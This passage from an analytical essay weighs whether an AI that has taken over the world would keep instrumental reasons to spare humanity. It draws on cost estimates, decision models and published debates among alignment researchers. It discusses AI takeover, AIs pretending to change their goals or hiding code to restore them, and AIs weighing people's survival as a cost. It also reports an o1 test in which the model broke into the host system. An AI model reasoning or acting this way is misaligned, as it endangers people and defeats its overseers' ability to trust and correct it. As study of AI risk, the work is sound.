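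The greater weakness is that nobody knows what aliens would reward. An alien AI that still served its makers might punish a successor that had killed humanity. One that had destroyed its makers might not care, or might see the killing as a sign of competence. Similarly, Barasz and colleagues prove that no program does best against every possible opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code.

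As with friendly and hostile simulators, the successor would have to weigh the chance of meeting aliens who reward mercy against the chance of meeting aliens who reward ruthlessness. Suppose that having the reputation those aliens reward would gain it a million planets, and that sparing humanity would lose it one. Sparing humanity would then be worthwhile only if the first chance exceeded the second by more than one in a million. The successor could not estimate either chance that precisely from anything it could observe from Earth.

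Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of powerful civilisations, which he calls a *cosmic host*, and that we have prudential as well as moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. A successor persuaded by this would have a reason to preserve humanity if the norms protected the makers of AI. Bostrom's argument does not establish that they would, and he warns that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings may be unwise.

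The successor could learn what one civilisation rewards by meeting it, but might still have others to meet. If the first was indifferent to humanity, the successor would have to decide whether to keep preserving people in case the next one was not.

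## Does it help that sparing humanity would be cheap?

Some of the reasons that might last longest, such as the need for a backup or the chance of meeting aliens who reward mercy, are very weak. But a weak reason is enough if the successor gains more by keeping people than it gives up. How long such a reason lasts therefore depends on how much the successor would have to give up and whether that amount shrinks over time.

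### Sunlight and delay

A successor that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap. A planet of radius $r$ at distance $d$ from the Sun catches a share of the sunlight equal to

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2.$$

The Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He got it from an AI model and checked only its order of magnitude, but it is right. It also agrees with *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), which puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts and the Sun's whole output at $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts.

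The successor bears this loss for as long as it leaves the gap. The loss could be much smaller if the successor preserved only people. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 billion watts, or four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth (though growing their food would take far more). The loss could also be much larger. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that building computers takes mass. A successor that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to leave it shining or light the Earth some other way.

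The fastest way for an AI to begin settling space might be to turn the whole Earth into factories for probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. Sparing it would mean a one-off loss from starting a little later, because the accelerating expansion of the universe constantly carries galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the region we could ever affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Its volume therefore shrinks each year by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies out of 20 billion. He gave the same fraction earlier in *The Precipice* (2020), and Matolcsi reports it correctly when he discusses what an AI would lose by sparing humanity.

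The delay would probably be shorter than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow a successor's industry by less than a month, and he thinks a delay of less than a year is very likely.

| What the successor would give up | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output | Continuously |
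| The energy that eight billion human bodies use | 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output | Continuously |
| A month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion of the reachable universe | Once |
| A year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe | Once |
| A million years' delay | 1 part in 5,000 of the reachable universe | Once |

The sunlight reaching the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, while a year's delay would lose the successor a similar fraction of the output of all the stars within reach. By Ord's figures, those stars give off about $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts, so a year's delay would lose $8 \times 10^{36}$ watts, or 40 billion billion times the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even a one-second delay would lose about a trillion times that sunlight. For a successor that means to settle the universe, nearly all the power lost by sparing the Earth would therefore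 come from the delay at the start.

It is also far more than the ten planets that Matolcsi's simulators would offer. Matolcsi accepts this and says the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose by waiting and promise it considerably more. He thinks they could do so even if expanding aliens increased the loss. He assumes that such aliens are at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have reached us already, and concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million. That limit is slightly too low. If aliens at that distance on every side set out when the successor did and travelled as fast, they would meet it after it had travelled 50 million light years. Starting a year late would move the border in by half a light year, reducing the radius of the successor's territory by one part in 100 million and the volume by three parts in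 100 million.

The successor could also have its own reasons to wait. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by even one part in five billion. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to spend time making sure it can control its probes before it sends them out. If the successor built its factories on Mars in the meantime, sparing the Earth might not delay it at all.

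### If upkeep keeps falling

The successor in the earlier stopping example gave up searching for a use for humans after seven periods, because their upkeep stayed at 0.5 while it came to think finding one less likely. If upkeep also falls by 10 per cent each period, the result is quite different.

| Empty periods so far | Expected gain from one more | Cost if upkeep falls 10% a period | Cost if upkeep falls 5% a period |
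|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.481 | 0.239 | 0.349 |
| 13 | 0.256 | 0.127 | 0.257 |
| 30 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.107 |

With the faster fall, the next period is always worth about twice the resources it takes. The successor therefore keeps searching, however unlikely success becomes, unless it finds a fact it could record. Keeping people for ever would take only 5 units in total. With the slower fall, the successor stops after thirteen periods.

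A one-time loss can still outweigh a reason to spare people that would otherwise last forever. The whole search has an expected gain of 10 and takes just under 5 in upkeep, so the successor gains about 5 by starting it. If sparing people would also delay its expansion, and it valued that loss at 6, it should remove them at once, even though every later period would have been worth its upkeep. A successor that had already accepted the delay could not get that time back, so only the upkeep would count against sparing people. Considering only what the successor gives up by sparing people, they are in most danger when its expansion begins.

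### Does the Earth get any cheaper?

The Earth may still matter just as much to a successor that spreads through space, even as it becomes a smaller share of the planets the successor holds. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make just as many out of the Earth when it holds a billion planets as when it holds a thousand. The number it can make grows in proportion to its resources, so giving up the Earth always means making one planet's worth fewer paperclips.

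Other goals have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra planet adds less than the one before. For example, if the value of $R$ planets is $\ln R$, losing one lowers the value by about $1/R$. A third kind of goal can be satisfied completely, after which further planets add nothing. The table gives the loss from sparing the Earth, scaled so that the loss to a successor with 1,000 planets is 1.

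| Planets held | Proportional goal | Logarithmic goal | Goal that a million planets satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Upkeep becomes negligible only in the last two columns. Even then, the benefit the successor hopes to get from people may lose value just as quickly. If people might show it how to acquire a thousand more planets, those planets are subject to the same diminishing returns as the Earth, so the comparison between benefit and upkeep doesn't change. Falling upkeep prolongs a reason to preserve humanity only if the benefit is something other than more of the same resources, such as the successor's own survival.

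The Earth's share of the successor's holdings also wouldn't keep shrinking by 10 per cent a period. If the successor expands at a steady speed in all directions, the volume it fills grows with the cube of time, so after 28 periods the Earth's share would fall by less than 10 per cent a period. If upkeep in the stopping example fell in line with that share, and the prize kept its value, the successor would search for 150 periods instead of seven before stopping.

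A proportional goal can still favour people if what they protect grows with the successor. Let $b$ be the chance that people save everything the successor has, for instance by restarting it, and let $\rho$ be the chance that they destroy it, for instance by building a rival. If giving up the Earth costs $e$ planets, a successor that holds $R$ planets expects to gain

$$(b - \rho)R - e$$

by keeping them. As $R$ grows, $e$ stops mattering and the decision depends on whether $b$ is larger than $\rho$. In the earlier example with a reserve of dormant machines, people saved the successor about once in 20 million years. With a billion planets at stake, that protection would be worth 50 planets a year, as long as one fault could still destroy all of them. But if people were likely to ruin the successor more often than once in 20 million years, it would do better without them, however little of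 its territory they used.

Both chances would probably fall as the successor grew more capable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a large enough advantage would need very few resources to guard against any danger from people. This removes one of the main drawbacks of keeping them, but an AI that strong is also less likely to need rescuing.

### Seventy-seven dollars

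Yudkowsky's essay argues against the claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to \$77 of the \$170 billion then held by the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger \$77, but that is no reason to expect him to. If he paid \$77 for things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy. Whether he gives the money depends on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. Offering him something in return wouldn't help either, because he would still buy it from whoever sold it most cheaply.

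A successor whose goal could be satisfied would be an exception, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect one. A company that built an AI content with a single solar panel would regard it as a failure and build a different one. An AI with a hundred desires would keep wanting more energy if more always helped with even one of them. An AI that wanted only a good enough result might still build a tireless successor to achieve it, because that would also be good enough. He supports this with a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the software, and had it print the answer. The test is evidence that training on hard problems makes a model persistent, but it is weaker evidence about how much energy a successor would want, since the model stopped when it had the answer.

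On the other side, Greenblatt thinks that even extremely weak motives to keep people alive could be enough. The AI might care slightly about people, or outsiders such as aliens or simulators might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. He puts the chance that some such motive exists at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it exists and is sufficient at about 70 per cent. One reader of his notes put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly from dealings with aliens. Because Greenblatt's and the reader's estimates both include the possibility that the AI cares about people, neither shows how likely people would be to survive on instrumental reasons alone.

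Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree less about how many resources a successor would lose by sparing humanity than about what kind of motive would lead it to accept the loss. If a successor devotes a fixed billionth of its resources to humanity, the loss from a month's delay falls well within that share. If instead it values humanity at a thousandth of a galaxy, it will never give up a whole galaxy to save humanity, even if it has billions of galaxies. Instrumental reasons usually work in the second way, because humanity's usefulness has a definite value to the successor that does not rise just because the successor has more resources.

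Redwood Research also lists cases in which a weak motive to spare humanity would fail. The successor might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value it could get by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss from galaxies slipping out of reach. (Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also be readier to make a deal with people instead of taking over.) The successor might also have competitors. If rival AIs were doubling their industry every year, about the pace Binder thinks possible, one that paused for a month would end up nearly 6 per cent smaller than the others. It might not risk pausing unless they all agreed to wait. Finally, a successor might never get round to something it cared so little about, as often happens with people and organisations.

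### What happens after the reason lapses

Once a successor no longer gains by keeping people, it could ignore, displace or deliberately remove them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model that is relevant to whether it would ignore or displace them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. An agent can act in each region, spending resources there or collecting them, and the value it places on the universe is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes that sum. They call a plan a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and yields some more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

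If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and uses only resources that the agent has to spare, then taking it can do no harm, so at least one of the agent's best plans includes collecting resources there. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best plan includes collecting them. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. Let $\Delta u$ be the most that the region's own condition could matter to it. The agent will still take the resources if

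$$U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}} > \Delta u,$$

where the left-hand side is how much better it can do elsewhere with them than without them.

An agent might collect resources without destroying anything, by trading with the inhabitants. In the model, it trades for as long as trade yields more than force. The value of human labour as a reason to preserve humanity could expire in much the same way. This suggests that once people's work lost its value, a successor would stop trading with them and look for the next most profitable use of the place where they lived.

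Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of zeros and ones. The agent can destroy a digit to get energy, or use energy to turn a zero into a one, and it wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it destroys every digit, or all but one, if there are enough zeros left to change elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it destroys some digits and turns practically all the rest into ones. Either way, inhabitants who liked their own mixture of zeros and ones would lose it.

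In the model, the much larger supply of energy elsewhere is also no reason for a successor to ignore the Earth, because it can take both. Anyone arguing that it would leave the Earth alone has to show that collecting the Earth's resources would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. By those figures, the living matter holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so a successor would have much more use for the land than for the bodies of the people on it.

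But the agent in the model knows everything and cares only about the final outcome, so it loses nothing by spending time on small gains. A real successor might leave the Earth alone while it had something better to do, just as the household left its old generator in the shed. This neglect could last indefinitely if the successor's goal were already satisfied, but with a proportional goal it would last only until the successor had machines to spare.

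Displacement could happen much sooner if the successor's industry were still on Earth. People now use about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure, and the Earth intercepts nearly 17,000 times as much sunlight. A successor that doubled its power use every year would, after only fourteen years, produce as much heat as the Sun sends us. The planet would be too hot for people before then, even if nobody wanted them dead. The successor could prevent this by moving its factories into space, but that brings back the delay. It could also keep people in shelters while it ruined everything outside, which Greenblatt thinks would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

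John Clark Levin doubts that people would die merely as a by-product of industry, because they would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His objection is strongest if the successor's reason to preserve humanity expires early, while people can still damage its factories or build a rival. Sparing them would then also mean putting up with their resistance, so a successor that had only wanted their land might decide to kill them. If the reason expired centuries later, people might be unable to resist, and the successor could take the land without attacking them first.

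## Can a temporary reason be turned into lasting protection?

People who could no longer resist a successor would be safe only if it kept sparing them after they stopped being useful. A temporary reason might still bring that about. While the reason held, the successor could change itself to keep sparing people afterwards. New reasons might also replace old ones, some of its doubts might never go away, and it might come to value people for their own sake.

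### Binding its later self

*Self-binding* means changing oneself so as to keep to a course even after the original reason for it is gone. For example, a successor that spared people for their labour could rewrite its goals so that it would still want people alive once robots did the work.

Omohundro gives a well-known argument that such a change would last. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he claims that almost all advanced AIs will protect their *utility functions*, the formal statements of what they want, from modification. In a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants it to burn them. If the agent let the arsonist change its goals, it would work against everything it now values. A successor that had come to want people alive would protect that goal for the same reason.

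Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested the argument in a mathematical model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. They proved that letting the agent choose its utility function is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that keeping its goals is one of such an agent's best options. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that all of its best options leave its goals essentially unchanged.

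Their example of an agent that fails the condition is a chess program with a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score. It then has no need to play chess. A successor that judged the future by whatever it would want later could drop its concern for people just as easily.

The same argument gives an AI a reason not to bind itself in the first place. If it wants only paperclips, a change that makes it care about people will normally lead to fewer paperclips. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might gain by letting others see its goals change. It might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would set back its other goals, to deter attackers.

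Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, who all also worked on the 2023 appeal, build on this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020). In their story, the programmers of a paperclip-making AI become afraid of it and ask how it can reassure them. A promise wouldn't work, because the AI would break it once it no longer feared the off switch. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later gives a third of the weight to human flourishing. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

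It may seem odd that an agent could serve its old goal better by giving it up, since it could keep the goal and act as if it had changed. But other agents respond to the goals they can see as well as to its behaviour. Let $p_b$ be the chance that people leave the AI running if it really changes its goals, $p_f$ the chance if it only pretends to, and $s$ the share of its original goal that it gives up by changing. The real change pays when

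$$p_b(1-s) > p_f.$$

If the AI in the story gave up half its paperclips, the real change would have to make people more than twice as likely to leave it running. A commitment only to keep people alive would give up a much smaller share. If it delayed the AI's expansion by a year, $s$ would be about one in five billion. The real change would then be better than pretending, even if people had only a one-in-a-million chance of seeing through it.

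If people could not tell the difference, $p_b$ and $p_f$ would be equal and an AI would never benefit from making the real change. Miller and colleagues accept this, and also that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably leave its goals alone. A successor is by definition in that position relative to people. It would therefore have to bind itself before it took over, or do so to reassure someone other than people.

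### What a young AI can promise

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could not tell whether the protections an AI offered were real. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they consider a young AI that offers people tools for reading its mind, and say people would have no way of knowing whether the tools worked. The AI could also help to build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design strong ones could make them easy for itself to bypass later.

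Yudkowsky and Soares add that a young AI might fail to bind its older self even if it sincerely wanted to. If an AI is trained to talk like an honourable person, that manner may control much of what it does while it is weak, but they expect this to break down once it becomes superintelligent. They would treat the weaker AI as "a different person" from the stronger one, and they point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

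This is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's argument. If becoming superintelligent turns an AI into a different agent, the change endangers all of its goals, including those unrelated to people. An AI that could keep a desire for paperclips through the change could presumably keep a concern for people too, as long as that concern was one of its goals and not just a promise.

Both arguments could be right about AIs at different stages. A very young AI may have no settled goals to preserve, and by the time it has some, it may no longer need anything from people. Self-binding requires an AI to learn to preserve its goals while it still needs people, and nobody knows how long the period when both are true would last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to think it could be long. The first AIs that are generally as capable as people might resist efforts to build superintelligence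 until they knew how to make it serve anyone's interests, including their own. That could take decades, during which people would still be strong enough to give the AIs a reason to reassure them.

People also don't need to do the checking themselves. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes leaving it to the simulators, who would understand the AI far better than people do.

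### Ways round a commitment

How long a commitment lasts depends partly on whether the AI makes it a goal or only a restraint on how it pursues other goals. In his talk, Omohundro considers giving an AI a revulsion to changing its own code. He thinks the AI would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to make the changes for it. A successor with a revulsion to killing people might likewise build a machine without that revulsion, but a successor that actually wanted people to live would have no reason to do so.

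An AI could also cheat by really changing its goals while hiding a program that would later restore the old ones. This would deceive anyone who inspected its goals, and the AI would not have to pretend in the meantime. But the changed AI would not want its old goals back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to search itself for such a program. They expect it to do this even if it remembers not being intelligent enough to write one, because its earlier self might have falsified its memories.

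A commitment could also end by agreement. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, with each changing its goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. Both give in because they expect so many extra thumbtacks that even a universe without paperclips seems better than fighting. The former paperclip maker has agreed to each change and ends up hating paperclips. A successor that gave people a third of the weight in its goals could also trade them away if someone offered it enough of the things that made up the other two-thirds.

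An AI could protect its commitment to people by refusing any change that looked worse by the standards of *any* utility function it had ever had. It could then never simply undo the commitment, since that would look worse to the version of it that cared about people. However, Miller and colleagues note that future allies may trust an AI less if its past goals constrain its present ones.

Fierce competition could weaken a commitment anyway. If many evenly matched AIs were fighting for the resources they needed to survive, each could gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to pleasing its allies and a little less to everything else. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might end up with nearly identical goals, in which their original aims played almost no part. A small weight on human welfare could survive this, and even spread as AIs adopted parts of one another's goals, but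 an AI under that much pressure might be unable to act on it and still survive.

### Many reasons at once

Humanity could do without a binding commitment if the AI successor always had at least one sufficient reason to preserve people. Suppose it has five such reasons, each enough by itself, and each with a constant chance of lapsing of about 1 per cent a year, so that each lasts 100 years on average. If they lapse independently, the first lapse comes after an average of only 20 years, because any of the five could be the first. With four reasons left, the next lapse comes an average of 25 years later.

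| Reasons in force | Average wait until one lapses | Average time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 4 | 25 years | 45 years |
| 3 | 33 years | 78 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 128 years |
| 1 | 100 years | 228 years |

With $n$ reasons, the average time until all of them are gone is

$$100\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ years}.$$

This sum grows very slowly as reasons are added. Five reasons last a little over twice as long as one. Forty, about the number in Turchin's letter, would last 428 years, and it would take more than 12,000 reasons to reach a thousand years. If preserving people were worthwhile only while at least two reasons held, the five would protect them for 128 years on average.

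Discovering new reasons would help much more than starting with a longer list. If the successor began with five reasons and discovered another every 20 years on average, it would take about 3,900 years for them to run out. But this assumes that it keeps discovering reasons at the same rate, and a successor that already knows a great deal about people should expect to find fewer new uses for them.

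The 228-year figure also assumes that the reasons end independently. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that AIs with fully mature technology would have no instrumental use for humanity. If so, one development could remove the need for labour, error-checking, information and a backup. If the same event ended all five reasons, they would last 100 years on average, the same as a single reason.

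The truth is probably in between. Suppose that half of each reason's chance of lapsing comes from an event that would end all five, and the other half from causes that affect only that reason. Each reason still lasts 100 years on average, but the last of the five lapses after an average of 167. Adding more reasons could never raise that average to 200 years, because the shared event arrives after 200 years on average.

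Reasons that depend on simulators or aliens are the best additions to a list of practical uses for humans, because better robots would not remove them. But a successor that decided to ignore all remote and speculative possibilities would lose both kinds of reason at once.

Assuming a constant chance of lapsing is also a simplification. The successor's need for human labour is very unlikely to end in the first year after a takeover but quite likely to end within a few decades. Several reasons that depend on the successor's abilities could therefore lapse at about the same time, even if no single event ended them all.

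### Doubt that never ends

A successor could learn everything it wanted to know about people and still be uncertain about itself. That uncertainty matters to an AI that wants a guarantee before it changes anything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial. An AI like that might hope to prove that all its later versions would reason correctly and keep its goals.

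Mathematical logic limits what the AI can prove about its own proofs. To trust them in general, it would have to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ (if it can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true) for every statement $\varphi$. But by Löb's theorem, which made the two FairBots cooperate, it can prove this only when it can also prove $\varphi$ itself. If it could prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

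When $\varphi$ is a contradiction such as $0=1$, the statement $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that the AI's formal system is consistent. The AI can therefore prove that its system is consistent only if the system can also prove $0=1$, which would make it inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to any system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why an AI would have difficulty handing over control to another. The first AI has to establish that the second will be right whenever it judges an action acceptable. If both reason in the same way, the first would have to establish that its own reasoning is sound, which it cannot do. It could avoid the problem by letting the second AI search for proofs but not act on them, and then checking each proof itself.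 But it would then have to stay in charge of the machine it had hoped would replace it.

Despite this limit, an AI can still prove many particular things about its own code. It can also prove that a somewhat weaker system is consistent. Or it can adopt stronger assumptions and use them to prove that its present system is consistent, though it then can't prove the same of the stronger system. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two others that avoid the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use proofs in their own models but don't expect real AIs to rely on proofs, since nobody can prove that a formal description matches the world. A successor could be extremely confident in itself because of its record, just as people trust arithmetic without a proof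 that it is consistent.

Suppose, though, that some doubt remains for good. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the successor has a flaw it can never detect, $g$ what it would gain by having people around if it did, and $c$ the cost of keeping them. Its doubt is a reason to keep them only if

$$\varepsilon g > c.$$

If people can do nothing about the flaw, $g$ is zero and the size of $\varepsilon$ doesn't matter. Even a successor that thought its reasoning had a 50% chance of being unsound would have no reason to keep them, because its plans would fail just as much with them as without them. It would be like the AI that could never find out whether to make paperclips or staples, and so acted on its best guess.

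People could make $g$ positive by reducing the doubt, but Gödel's and Löb's theorems give them no special ability to do so. A person might assume that the successor's system is consistent, but the successor could make that assumption without her. She could be worth consulting only while she caught actual mistakes that artificial critics missed.

People could also serve as a backup, by rebuilding the successor if a hidden flaw destroyed it. This benefit could last as long as the successor doubted that it was free of such flaws, provided that it never found a better backup. A reserve of dormant machines would make people much less valuable as a backup, even if the successor's doubt remained the same. If people were more likely to exploit the flaw than to repair the damage, $g$ would be negative, and the successor's doubt would be a reason not to preserve them.

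### From useful to valued

The remaining possibility is that a successor comes to want people to survive for their own sake. The AI in the paperclip story deliberately changes its goals in this way because people could switch it off. After the change, it wants people to flourish whether or not they can still switch it off.

Habit can have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour this way. Keeping promises is useful because it builds a reputation, but it was easier for evolution to produce a general dislike of cheating than to produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. People now feel that dislike even when nobody would find out. Similarly, an AI that had done well in training by looking after people might come to like doing it. This would have to happen fairly early, because a mature successor could work out in each case whether people were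 useful and would have less need of a habit.

Another possible source is human writing, which developers use to train today's models. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this might leave an AI caring about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took hardly any resources. One reader objected that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and other species, so an AI that learned from them might do no better.

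If the successor valued people for their own sake, its reason to preserve them would not be instrumental. It would still have that reason if it found a more efficient way to do their work, because the reason would not depend on their being useful.

### Would an AI care a little?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the FairBot paper, and Soares have disagreed about whether an AI would care about people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them for the resources they use, or to stop them from building a rival. He agrees that an AI that liked having people around would spare them, but thinks making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it human values in full.

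Christiano replied in the comments that sparing people would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. With so little at stake, he thinks, almost any preference the AI had about people would determine whether it spared them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more than that to protect fictional characters from mistreatment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways one could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Humans are the only species this intelligent so far, and they care a little about weaker creatures.

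An AI could also have a slight preference against preserving humanity. It might dislike people a little, or want the Earth in particular for a data centre. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might fight one another or be too weak to take control without killing people.

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he counts as killing the originals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues further that an AI's concern for people would be mixed with its other preferences, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Such an AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or copy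 people's brains into a simulation to save space.

Christiano finds this unconvincing, because anyone who wanted to help a weaker species would notice if that species hated the help and would try something else. Soares has since become somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep and alter people instead of killing them.

Much of the disagreement concerns how good people's lives would be. Some of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as failures would still contain living humans, such as a small world governed forever by the moral opinions of the 2020s. Survival depends mainly on whether the AI would accept a substitute for people. An AI that valued these particular people would not, but one that valued only some quality people happen to have, such as being interesting to talk to, could build something with more of that quality. It would then be back to choosing whichever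 means took the fewest resources.

Several of Christiano's reasons for expecting mercy are also instrumental, so they could still expire. One is that humans might simulate AIs and reward the kind ones.

A slight concern for people would also have to survive the successor's improvements to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that it would not, because an AI reflecting on its jumble of drives would keep some and discard others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs are competent enough to prevent their values from drifting, even a minimal concern could last indefinitely.

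That would take extraordinary accuracy. If each redesign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the concern, it would more likely than not be gone after about 700 redesigns. For the concern to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million redesigns, the risk of losing it in each one could be no more than about one in 100 million. A successor might achieve that accuracy anyway to protect its other goals. Its concern for people would then be as safe as those goals, unless the successor chose to discard it.
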